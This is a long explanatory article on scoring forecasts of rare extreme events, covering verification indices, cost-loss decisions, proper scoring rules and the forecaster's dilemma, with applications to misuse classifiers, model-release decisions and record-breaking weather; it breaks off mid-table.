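| 1 in 10 | 92.6% | 63% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 100 | 98.8% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.85% | 25% | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.98% | 16% | 0.09 | 0.67 |

This forecaster catches 16% of events that happen once in 10,000 cases, about 1,600 times the share expected by chance. Yet the share of correct forecasts makes the forecaster look almost perfect at these rarest events, while the threat score makes the forecasts look nearly worthless.

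### The extremal dependence indices

Ferro and Stephenson's solution is to measure how fast performance declines, which need not itself decline to zero. Their index is

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

When there are as many forecasts as events and p is small, F is close to p, so ln F is about ln p. Ln H is about (β − 1) ln p. Substituting both into the index gives a limit of 2/β − 1. The limit is 1 if hits become rare only as fast as the events, 0 for random forecasts, and negative for forecasts worse than random. At Eskdalemuir the index settled near two-thirds, which corresponds to β = 1.2.

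A symmetric version, SEDI, adds two terms to each half of the fraction:

SEDI = (ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)) / (ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H))

The symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI) has the same limit as the extremal dependence index (EDI) as events become rarer, and swapping the labels "event" and "non-event" doesn't change its value. Both indices improve on the earlier extreme dependency score, which ignored false alarms, so a forecaster could score perfectly by always forecasting the event. The UK Met Office and ECMWF have since used SEDI to verify rainfall forecasts.

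Ferro and Stephenson want forecasters to recalibrate before calculating these indices, by moving the forecast threshold until forecasts are as frequent as events, and to report the original bias separately. Finley forecast tornadoes twice as often as they occurred, but his yes-or-no forecasts have no threshold to move. His EDI of 0.72 therefore isn't properly comparable with the one for Eskdalemuir.

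The limit also does not depend on k, so two forecasters with the same β approach the same index even if one has a k three times as large and so catches three times as many events. SEDI is undefined if any of the four counts is zero, which happens easily with rare events. EDI reaches its maximum of 1 whenever there are no misses, even if there are false alarms.

A better formula also can't make up for having too few events. If the forecaster in the table above had only 1,000 cases at a base rate of 1 in 100, there would be ten events. Ferro and Stephenson's standard error formula would then give an approximate 95% interval for the EDI of 0.45 to 0.94, which covers both mediocre and excellent forecasts.

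If forecasts have an adjustable threshold, meteorologists can plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every setting and score the whole curve. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An extension of WeatherBench 2 to binary hydroclimatic forecasts*, calculated 17 measures for physics-based and machine-learned models and chose a score of this kind as their main one because it was relatively insensitive to how rare the extremes were. The score measures how well forecasts distinguish events from non-events, but it doesn't determine which threshold a user should choose.

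### When to act on a forecast

That choice depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose protecting against an event costs C whether or not the event happens, and being unprotected when it does happen costs L. If the event has probability p, someone who protects pays C, and someone who doesn't pays p × L on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper when

p > C / L

A fruit grower who can spend $1,000 on heaters to save a $20,000 crop should switch them on whenever the chance of frost exceeds 5%. Most of the time there will be no frost, and the grower will still have decided correctly. If the heaters would save only half the crop, the loss to count is the $10,000 they can prevent, and the threshold rises to 10%.

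The rule also shows who could have used Finley's forecasts. If C is the cost of protecting once and L is the loss from a tornado without protection, someone who protected whenever Finley forecast a tornado would have paid 100C + 23L over the season. Protecting every time would have cost 2,803C, and never protecting 51L. Following Finley was therefore cheapest for anyone whose C/L was between 0.85% and 28%. Protecting every time was cheapest below that range, and never protecting was cheapest above it.

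Meteorologists measure how much a forecast saves a user compared with always protecting or never protecting, whichever is cheaper. They express this as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. When the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents equals the base rate, here 1.8%, this share equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate (H − F). Peirce's 0.52 therefore means that Finley's forecasts gave a user with that ratio 52% of the savings from perfect ones. Peirce also published a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks may be the first analysis of the economic value of weather forecasts.

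Probabilities can serve more people than a yes-or-no forecast because each user can choose how likely an event must be before they act. Whether a forecast has value for a user depends on their cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss those precautions would prevent. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single one-day forecast of unusually warm weather had value for ratios from 6% to 56%, while an ensemble had value for ratios from 1% to 71%. The gain at the low end matters most for disasters, since *GenCast* (2023) gives 1% to 20% as the typical range for severe weather.

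Which weather model is better can depend on the ratio. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model with its machine-learned AIFS. In some cities in Southern Europe, the physics-based model caught more of the extreme events and was more valuable where protection was cheap, while AIFS gave fewer false alarms and was more valuable where protection was expensive.

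If acting on a warning costs C and prevents a loss of L, a model with x more hits and y more false alarms than another costs (x + y)C more to act on and saves xL more. It is the better choice when C/L is below x / (x + y). For example, if a city has 100 dangerously hot days, model A might catch 80 with 60 false alarms, and model B 65 with 20. A has 15 more hits and 40 more false alarms, so it is better for anyone whose C/L is below 27%. B has the higher threat score, 0.54 against 0.50, but a hospital with a low C/L should still use A.

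Olivetti and colleagues also added penalties for losses that build up over repeated misses and for users' loss of trust after repeated false alarms. With these assumptions, their conclusions often differed substantially from those based on skill alone. Sometimes a decision doesn't show which model is better. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) compared two models on when to protect people against temperatures above 36°C. At many places in central Europe, it never got hot enough for either model to trigger protection, so their costs were identical.

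### A misuse filter facing one harmful request in 100,000

AI developers use classifiers to flag requests for help with things like weapons or cyberattacks. The weather measures apply to these directly, although the application here is an inference and the figures are invented. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

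| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 99,999 | 100,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,906 |

The classifier is right 99% of the time, but only about one in 1,054 of its flags is correct. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time, because only one case in 100,000 should be flagged. Similarly, someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right more often than Finley.

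The developer might not expect this from its own tests. In a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same classifier would flag 950 harmful ones and 10 harmless ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct. The false alarm ratio doesn't carry over from the test to the real service. The hit rate and false alarm rate do, but only if the test requests resemble the real ones, as Ferro and Stephenson require of any sample. Harmful requests that the developer's staff wrote may be easier to catch than those of a determined attacker.

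The EDI isn't much help to this developer. It is 0.98, close to perfect, because the classifier separates the two kinds of request very well, yet the classifier flags a thousand times as many requests as there are harmful ones. If the developer recalibrated it to flag only 100 requests a day, it might catch 40 attacks and miss 60, for an EDI of 0.86. Recalibrating this way makes sense when comparing two classifiers, but it would be a bad way to run a classifier in practice.

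Whether a thousand false alarms per hit is too many depends on what happens after a flag. If a larger model checks each flagged request at a cost of one cent, the developer pays about $10.50 for every harmful request it catches. If a person reads each one at a cost of $5, the developer pays about $5,270 per catch. Refusing all flagged requests would turn away almost 100,000 legitimate ones a day. The one-cent check is worthwhile if an average harmful request does more than $10.50 of damage, which is easy to believe for requests about weapons.

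A second check can then make the more demanding steps practical. If it flags 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, about 86 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests remain, or one harmful request in 13. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two models with similar training data will probably miss some of the same disguised requests.

Misses are harder to count here than in weather forecasting, though Finley also worried that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to notice every tornado. The developer in this example would have to read about two million unflagged requests to find one harmful one. Unlike in weather forecasting, there are also attackers who can try again. Someone who sends ten differently worded requests has a 40% chance of getting at least one past a classifier with a 95% hit rate, if the attempts are independent. But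 a developer that bans an account after one confirmed hit needs to catch only one of the ten. It may therefore be more useful to count hits and misses per attacker than per request.

### Deciding whether to release a model

A decision about releasing a model has the same structure, with fewer cases and higher stakes. Suppose that delaying a release to add stronger safeguards costs $200 million. If the model has a dangerous ability and the developer releases it without those safeguards, the average loss is $20 billion, counting the cases where nobody misuses it. The ratio is 1%. (These figures are invented too.)

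Suppose the evaluators think there is a 5% chance that the model has the ability. The model is very probably below the threshold, but the developer should still add the safeguards. Over 100 such releases, adding them every time would cost $20 billion and be unnecessary in about 95 cases, while never adding them would lose $100 billion on average. When misses are this expensive, a good policy produces mostly false alarms, so critics can't show that a developer was too cautious just by pointing to models that turned out to be harmless.

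A verdict of "not crossed", such as Anthropic's on Mythos 5.2 and biology, is therefore not enough for this decision, because it leaves out the probability that the verdict is wrong.

The fruit grower pays for the heaters and also owns the crop, whereas an AI developer pays for the delay but most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If the developer expected to bear only $1 billion of the $20 billion loss, its own ratio would be 20%, and at a 5% risk it would save money by releasing the model without the safeguards. It could be honest about the probability and still act too late for everyone else. This is an argument for having regulators set the level of risk at which developers must act, or for making developers liable for more of the damage.

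False alarms also do harm that the simple rule leaves out. If a company delays five releases for dangers that don't appear, its staff may take the sixth warning less seriously, much as users do in Olivetti and colleagues' framework. This added harm is a reason to prefer safeguards that are cheap and easy to remove.

### If nobody can state the loss

One objection is that nobody knows L for an AI-assisted pandemic. A grower can look up the price of fruit, but estimates of the pandemic's damage could differ by a factor of 100 or more, and some people refuse to put a price on lives.

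The calculation can't give a precise threshold, but many decisions don't need one. If a delay costs $200 million and the probability of the loss is 5%, the developer only has to judge whether the loss would exceed $4 billion. People who disagree widely about the size of the loss may also agree on what to do. Someone who puts it at $2 billion would add safeguards above a 10% probability, and someone who puts it at $200 billion would add them above 0.1%. They agree whenever the probability is outside that range, and within it they know that their disagreement is about the size of the loss.

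If one classifier has a higher hit rate and a lower false alarm rate than another, it is better at every cost-loss ratio, so the comparison doesn't require specifying a loss. If neither has both advantages, an analyst can publish a curve of each classifier's value across all ratios, and users can look up the value at their own ratio. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) does this for electricity companies deciding when to send out repair crews before a storm. Richardson (2014) adds that users without an explicit cost and loss still know which kind of error matters more to them.

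A developer's decisions can also be checked for consistency. Suppose it adds safeguards at a 2% chance of a dangerous cyber ability but not at a 10% chance of a dangerous biological one, and the safeguards cost the same. It is acting as if the cyber loss were more than 50 times the cost of the safeguards and the biological loss less than 10 times. Few people would defend treating the cyber loss as the larger one, so the developer would have to explain its decisions or change one of them.

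The objection is strongest for the worst outcomes. If someone counts human extinction as an almost unlimited loss, C/L is practically zero, and the rule recommends every available safeguard for every model, however small the risk. If the loss is very large but finite, the decision may depend on whether its probability is 0.1% or 0.01%. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that even weather models provide little if any value for rain and wind extremes when C/L is below 1%.

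## Scoring probabilities, and the error of judging forecasts only by disasters

If the decision to release an AI model depends on whether a risk is 0.1% or 0.01%, the developer needs to know whose probabilities to trust. One outcome isn't enough to tell, so meteorologists give each forecast a penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome, then compare forecasters by their average penalty over many cases. The penalty must be chosen carefully, because some obvious choices reward forecasters for stating probabilities they don't believe.

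### The Brier score

The Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability of an event and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. To check this for the Brier score, suppose the event has probability p. The expected score is

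p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast f, and it is zero only when f = p, so forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe.

Without the squaring, the rule would no longer reward honest forecasts. If the penalty were the absolute difference between f and x, its expected value would be p + f(1 − 2p). For any p below one half, that grows with f, so a forecaster who believed there was a 30% chance of a flood would do best to forecast zero. *Ensemble verification and extreme events* (Ferro, 2017) uses this rule as its example of an improper score.

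The term p(1 − p) remains even when the forecast is perfect. An average Brier score of exactly zero is therefore a warning sign, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out, because it means every forecast was either 0% or 100%. The term is 0.21 for an event with a 30% chance but only 0.001 for one with a 0.1% chance, so nearly everyone's scores look excellent when the event is rare. Ferro recommends comparing forecasts of different events by their skill, though Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, warn that a skill score can be improper even when the score it is based on is proper.

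### How many cases it takes to expose a forecast of zero

Suppose an event has probability p in every case. Anna always says p, and Ben always says zero. Anna is the better forecaster, but their Brier scores can take a very long time to show it.

When the event happens, Ben scores 1 and Anna scores (1 − p)², so Anna is ahead by 2p − p². When it doesn't happen, Ben scores 0 and Anna p², so she is behind by p². Her average advantage is

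p(2p − p²) − (1 − p)p² = p²

The two possible results differ by 2p, so her advantage varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 2p√(p(1 − p)). Over n independent cases, the standard error of the average is that figure divided by √n. Setting the average advantage equal to two standard errors gives

n = 16(1 − p)/p

For rare events this is about 16/p cases, including about 16 events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) derives the mean and variance of a score difference for earthquake forecasts, and the formula follows from these.

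| Probability of the event | Cases needed | Events expected among them |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37 | 11 |
| 5% | 304 | 15 |
| 1% | 1,584 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 15,984 | 16 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because with that many cases Anna's expected lead is two standard errors, so her actual lead will reach that level only about half the time. She needs roughly twice as many cases for an 80% chance of reaching it. Ben can easily win in a short record. If the event has a 0.1% chance in each of 1,000 cases, there is a 37% chance that it never happens, and then Ben has a perfect score.

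Two forecasters who both give sensible small probabilities are even harder to tell apart. Serafini and colleagues imagine 10,000 cells of space and time, with one forecast giving each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and another giving a third of that. Using confidence intervals for the score difference, they favor the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than 2 do. If the higher forecast is exactly right, an average of 10 cells will have an earthquake. The chance of more than 12 is then only about 21%, so 10,000 cases would usually be too few to tell which forecast is better.

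### When a forecast of zero beats a reasonable guess

The expected Brier score depends on the distance between the forecast f and the true probability p, so a forecast of zero does better than any forecast above 2p. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) argues that this disqualifies the score. In one of his examples, an event happens once in 1,000 cases. One forecaster says it is impossible, and another says its probability is 1 in 400. The first gets the better expected score despite ruling out something that does happen, while the second made a decent attempt at estimating a small probability.

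The rule for acting on a forecast helps explain why. Someone whose cost-loss ratio is c should take precautions when the probability exceeds c. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the forecast misleads only people with ratios between p and f, and each loses on average the gap between c and p, as a share of the loss at stake. Adding this up over ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives (f − p)²/2, half the excess in the Brier score, so the Brier score gives all ratios equal weight. In Jewson's example, a forecast of zero misleads only people with ratios below 0.1%, while a forecast of 1 in 400 misleads those between 0.1% and 0.25%, a wider band.

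That weighting is reasonable for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but poor for disasters, where cheap precautions can prevent enormous losses. Jewson's example is a good reason to use a different score for very small probabilities, but not much of a reason to stop using the Brier score for events with a 30% chance.

The Brier score can also favor an ensemble that never shows a rare event over one that shows it at the right rate. Ferro considers a 50-member ensemble and an event that happens 1% of the time. If each member shows the event 1% of the time, as it should, the ensemble's probability varies by chance between 0%, 2% and 4%, which adds about 0.0002 to the expected Brier score. An ensemble that never shows the event adds only 0.0001. Ferro's "fair" version of the score subtracts an estimate of what this chance variation adds. AI evaluators would have the same problem if they gave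 a model 50 attempts at a task and reported the share of successes as its chance of succeeding next time.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, and again lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% gets a penalty of 2.3, a forecast of 1% gets 4.6, and a forecast of 0.1% gets 6.9. A forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty, which later forecasts can't offset, however good they are.

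This score is also proper, because its expected value, −p ln f − (1 − p) ln(1 − f), is lowest when f = p. It gives people with a ratio of c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)) instead of weighting all ratios equally, so someone with a ratio of 0.1% counts about 250 times as much as someone with a ratio of 50%.

With the logarithmic score, Ben's forecasts of zero receive an infinite penalty as soon as one event happens. There is a 95% chance of seeing at least one event within about 3/p cases, far fewer than 16/p, but Ben can avoid the infinite penalty by forecasting a tiny probability instead of zero. The two earthquake forecasts differ by a factor of three, and separating their scores by two standard errors still takes about 26 events with the logarithmic score, compared with about 36 with the Brier score.

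The heavy penalty can also give a few observations too much influence. Serafini and colleagues note this problem in likelihood-based comparisons, which work the same way. A forecaster who makes hundreds of good forecasts but carelessly gives zero probability to one event that happens gets the same infinite average penalty as someone who said zero every time. Serafini and colleagues suggest the logarithmic score where overconfidence could lead to deaths and the Brier score where it is less dangerous.

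### Scoring a whole range of outcomes

A wind forecast has to cover many possible speeds. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) handles this by applying the Brier score at every possible threshold and adding up the results. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and y is what happened, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was z or less and 0 otherwise. The result is in the units of the forecast, such as knots. If the forecast is a single number, it is simply the size of the error.

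For the storm that is equally likely to bring a town 100-knot or 20-knot winds, a forecast of 60 knots is the best choice under squared error, but its CRPS is 40. A forecast that gives each outcome a 50% chance has a Brier score of 0.25 at every threshold between 20 and 100 knots, so its CRPS is 0.25 × 80 = 20. A forecaster can therefore get a better CRPS by describing both possibilities.

### The forecaster's dilemma

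An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. Three years later a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter, after a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. According to Serafini and colleagues, in the days before the earthquake the estimated probability of a large one near the town was around 0.1%. The earthquake alone can't show that this number was wrong. If it was right, no large earthquake would follow about 999 in every 1,000 such forecasts, and those forecasts don't lead to trials.

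*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) is named for the problem facing a forecaster whom people judge only after disasters. An honest forecaster will usually look bad, and the way to look good is to always predict disaster. The Brier score shows this for a yes-or-no event. Among cases where the event happened, the score is (1 − f)², where f is the forecast probability and lower scores are better, so a forecast of 100% scores best whatever the true probability was.

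The same thing happens with forecasts of size. Under squared error, the best fixed forecast is the mean of the outcomes being scored. If only outcomes above some high level are scored, that is the mean of the extreme outcomes. Suppose the wind in a town averages 15 knots overall but 80 knots in storms above 64 knots. If only those storms are scored, the best fixed forecast is 80 knots every day.

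Lerch and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 10,000 cases. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part (variance 1/3) and unpredictable noise (variance 2/3). The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and gave the correct distribution around it. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but always added 2.5 to the forecast. The table gives their average scores over all cases and over the top 5%, where outcomes were above 1.64.

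| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

Over all cases, the extremist's squared error is ten times the perfect forecaster's, but in the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, the extremist does better on both scores. Outcomes in those cases average about 2.06. Only a third of that was predictable, so the perfect forecasts average about 0.69 and look far too low. The extremist's forecasts average 3.19, which is too high, but by a smaller amount.

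The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part of the outcome large enough, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme events alone.

They also found the problem in real data when they compared four statistical models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only roughly the most extreme tenth of quarters, the model that had been best overall lost its lead. All four models also appeared to be worse at predicting inflation in the current quarter than a year ahead, which makes no sense as a measure of skill.

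Selecting cases by forecast rather than by outcome avoids this problem. An analyst can take every forecast above 20% and count how many of the events happened, which is the usual check of calibration.

### Threshold-weighted scores

People who care about extremes still need some way to concentrate on them. The remedy is to keep every case but count only the thresholds that matter. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by putting a weight w(z) inside the integral:

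twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The simplest choice is to set w(z) to 1 above some level r and to 0 below it. On a calm day, the score is then the same whether the forecast was for 10 knots or 20, but it still penalizes any probability the forecaster gave to winds above r. Discarding the calm days removes that penalty.

Suppose a town has 100-knot winds on 1 occasion in 100 and 20-knot winds otherwise, and r is 64 knots, the lower limit of hurricane strength. Here the twCRPS counts only the 36 knots between 64 and 100. Someone who always forecasts 100 knots gets a penalty of 36 on every calm occasion, for an average of 35.64. Someone who always gives a 1% chance of 100 knots averages 36 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.356, so always forecasting 100 knots now scores a hundred times worse.

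But someone who always forecasts 20 knots averages 0.36, almost the same as the honest forecaster. This is the Brier comparison multiplied by 36, so telling them apart would take the same 1,584 cases. In the simulation, the twCRPS was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. The weighting resolves the dilemma but does not make up for the shortage of events.

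In small samples, a threshold-weighted score can even favor the worse forecast. If the threshold r is higher than every observation in the sample, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above r, and whoever put least there wins. In tests with 100 observations, Lerch and colleagues found that when the true distribution had many extremes, raising the threshold increasingly led the twCRPS to favor a forecast with too few of them. They also found that weighted scores were generally little or no better than ordinary ones at detecting the better forecaster. A threshold-weighted score is therefore most useful for finding where a forecaster does well, given plenty of data.

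Weather researchers now use these scores to compare machine-learned and physics-based models. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, warn that studies of a few famous storms can fall into the forecaster's dilemma. They instead scored 32 months of US rainfall forecasts from GraphCast, a machine-learned model, and HRRR, a physics-based model with a much finer grid. To avoid penalizing a slightly misplaced storm twice, they treated all the forecast values in an area around each weather station as an ensemble. When the areas used for the two models were nearly equal in size, HRRR was better at predicting extreme rain only at short lead times. They also cite an earlier study in which ordinary squared error showed no significant difference between meteorologists' temperature forecasts and automated ones, but a threshold-weighted version showed that the meteorologists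 were better at extremes. Much of the dispute over record-breaking events concerns rankings that change with the score.

### A limit that no proper score can escape

Even with unlimited data and the right weights, scores can't answer some questions about extremes. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that a forecast can be badly wrong about how quickly the chance of an event falls as its size grows, yet have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. This holds for every proper score with finite expected values, including the weighted ones.

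In the proof, G is the true distribution and F is one with a heavier tail, meaning that very large outcomes are far more likely under F. Mixing a small share λ of F into G gives a new forecast. Brehmer and Strokorb show that its expected score differs from that of G by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number, so the difference goes to zero as λ does. But however small λ is, F dominates the mixture for large enough outcomes.

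For example, suppose the true chance that an accident costs more than x billion dollars is 1/x⁴ (for x above 1), while under F it is 1/x². If one part of F is mixed into 10,000 parts of the true distribution, the forecast chance of a loss above $10 billion rises by only 1%, and nobody would notice the change in the scores. But the forecast chance of a loss above $1 trillion becomes about 100 times too high, and the error keeps growing for larger losses.

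The theorem is narrower than its title may suggest, because it concerns the shape of the tail in the limit. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that people usually want something less extreme, such as a high percentile or the average loss beyond it, which scores can assess better. The Brier and logarithmic scores still work for the probability of exceeding one stated level, such as $1 billion in damage, because that is an ordinary yes-or-no forecast. Machine-learning researchers face the same limits. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on models that predict whole distributions, cautions that similar scores needn't mean similar tails and that rare events can require large samples.

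### Scoring the people who evaluate AI models

After a serious AI incident, journalists and politicians will look for the people who predicted it. An evaluator who called every model dangerous will have predicted every incident, so Lerch and colleagues' argument applies directly, though they don't discuss AI.

In this invented example, four evaluators each give probabilities for 100 questions of the form "Will outside testers get this model to complete this task within a year?" One evaluator considers ten of the questions risky and gives 30% for those and 1% for the other 90. Each of the other three gives a single probability for all 100. The testers then try every task and succeed at four, three of them from the risky group.

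| Evaluator | Brier, all 100 | Logarithmic, all 100 | Brier, only the 4 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for ten, 1% for the rest | 0.031 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Always 4% | 0.038 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Always 0% | 0.040 | infinite | 1.00 |
| Always 80% | 0.616 | 1.55 | 0.04 |

A regulator who looked only at the four successes would hire the evaluator who always says 80%, even though that evaluator has by far the worst Brier score of the four evaluators over all the questions. A developer who defended its evaluators by listing only models that turned out to be harmless would make the opposite mistake, because the evaluator who always says 0% gets a perfect score on that list. To avoid both errors, someone has to record the forecasts for every model, including those that get no further attention.

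With only four events, the table is weak evidence that the careful evaluator beats the one who always says zero on the Brier score. The difference is 0.009, about one standard error. The logarithmic score clearly favors the careful evaluator, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, which the other evaluator did four times. An organization that found an infinite penalty unworkable could forbid forecasts below, say, 0.1%, which would cap the penalty for any one forecast at 6.9, but evaluators who believed the risk was smaller would then have to overstate it.

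Evaluators who attach probabilities to their "below the threshold" verdicts will still need many verdicts to test those probabilities. If an evaluator gives each model a 5% chance of crossing a threshold, distinguishing those forecasts from a constant forecast of 0% with the Brier score would take about 304 independent cases, and no developer has that many models. For events with about a 30% chance, 37 cases would be enough, which is a good reason to forecast smaller test results as well. A good record on those forecasts is only indirect evidence of how well the evaluator forecasts rarer and more dangerous events.

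### If one catastrophe outweighs the whole record

One objection to average scores is that an evaluator could do very well on a thousand small questions and still give a 0% chance to the one event that kills a million people. Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, has long argued along these lines. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he objects that researchers too often treat yes-or-no predictions as a stand-in for the harm or benefit people experience. A forecast of "damage above $1 billion" is equally correct whether the damage is $2 billion or $2 trillion.

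It is tempting to respond by making catastrophes count for more in the score, but that brings the forecaster's dilemma back. Suppose an evaluator believes the chance of a catastrophe is p, and the scorer multiplies the Brier penalty by w whenever one happens. The evaluator's best forecast is then

f = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With p at 1% and w at 100, the best-scoring forecast is about 50%. Lerch and colleagues show more generally that weighting a proper score by the outcome makes it improper. Developers who acted on such forecasts could not tell whether a forecast of 50% meant a 50% chance or a 1% chance.

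The size of the catastrophe should instead affect the decision, since a large enough loss makes even an honest 1% forecast worth acting on. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) make a similar division in *False Dichotomy Alert*, their reply to Taleb and his co-authors. They argue that forecasters should supply accurate probabilities, and policymakers should decide how many false alarms they will accept. Tetlock's group had won a US intelligence forecasting competition, with average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of various rivals on more than 400 questions.

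Better forecasters help even very cautious policymakers. In Tetlock and colleagues' illustration, policymakers who want to catch 84% of real threats must accept a false alarm rate of 67% with ordinary forecasters but only 50% with the best ones. For policymakers who insist on catching 99%, the rates are 96% and 90%. This benefit is much smaller, so the objection has some force for people who can't tolerate any misses.

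It is a stronger argument against the idea that a good record on ordinary questions carries over to catastrophes. The competition used questions about outcomes that experts had given a 10% to 90% chance. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the gains from their methods may shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested where this happens. A direct test could not settle it either, because the test would take 16/p years, which is 160,000 years for an event with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year.

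So a good average score isn't evidence that someone can judge the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a developer shouldn't present it as evidence of that. But giving up on probabilities would leave no way to choose between warnings. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people can invent a worst-case story about almost any technology, and anyone who takes some of these stories seriously and dismisses others is already judging how likely they are. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in the fall of 2019 if intelligence briefers had raised their estimate of the chance of a pandemic the next year from 1% to 10%. They also ask whether a record of the briefers' past accuracy would have made him more likely to act.

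## Do machine-learned weather models miss record-breaking events?

People are least prepared for weather they have never experienced, so forecasts of record-breaking events matter more than most. In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that machine-learned models forecast such events worse than a leading physics-based model. By October, other papers had reversed that ranking by scoring forecasts differently, and Zhang co-authored one of them. Much of the disagreement is about which comparison is fair.

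### The evidence for the physics-based model

There is good reason to expect machine-learned models to perform poorly on record-breaking events. A model trained on 39 years of weather has no examples of a place being hotter than its record for those years, whereas the equations in a physics-based model hold equally well above and below the record. Earlier tests mostly looked at individual storms and heat waves, but Zhang and colleagues wanted a sample large enough for statistical analysis.

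They split the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature in the ERA5 reanalysis between 1979 and 2017, and they counted a heat record whenever a temperature in 2020 exceeded it. They found 162,751 heat records and, using the same method for cold and wind, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. With two readings a day there were about 179 million cases, so roughly one in 1,100 was a heat record. One heat wave can break records in many neighboring cells, so there were far fewer separate events than records.

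The physics-based model was HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution single run. The main machine-learned models compared with it were GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which also each give a single forecast. Over all cases, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the biggest advantage in the first few days. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

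The machine-learned models' forecasts were also too cool on record hot days and too warm on record cold days, and the error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests "an implicit cap" near the most extreme values in the training data. The models forecast too few records and tended to go wrong on the same events, so consulting all three would have protected a forecaster less than consulting three models with independent errors. Co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded in a press release from KIT (2026), the German institute where Zhang works, that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

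Scoring only the cases where a record was broken rewards models that exaggerate, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran further checks. They shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down, which changes how often it predicts a record, and compared the share of records it correctly predicted with the share of its record forecasts that came true. HRES did better at every lead time. They also compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, which selects cases by forecast rather than by outcome, and HRES again did better.

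These checks make it unlikely that the result is a simple selection mistake. But the main comparison measured HRES against ECMWF's own analysis and the machine-learned models against ERA5. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a coarser grid. The ranking for temperature depended on which dataset was used as the truth, but HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with either dataset.

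### Why a perfect average looks too cool

The machine-learned models in Zhang's test forecast something close to the average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect forecast of that average would be less extreme than the weather on record days.

Suppose the possible temperatures on certain afternoons follow a bell curve with a mean of 36°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 38°C. The best forecast of the average is 36°C every time. The table shows how that forecast looks if we keep only the hotter outcomes.

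| Cases kept | Average outcome | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|
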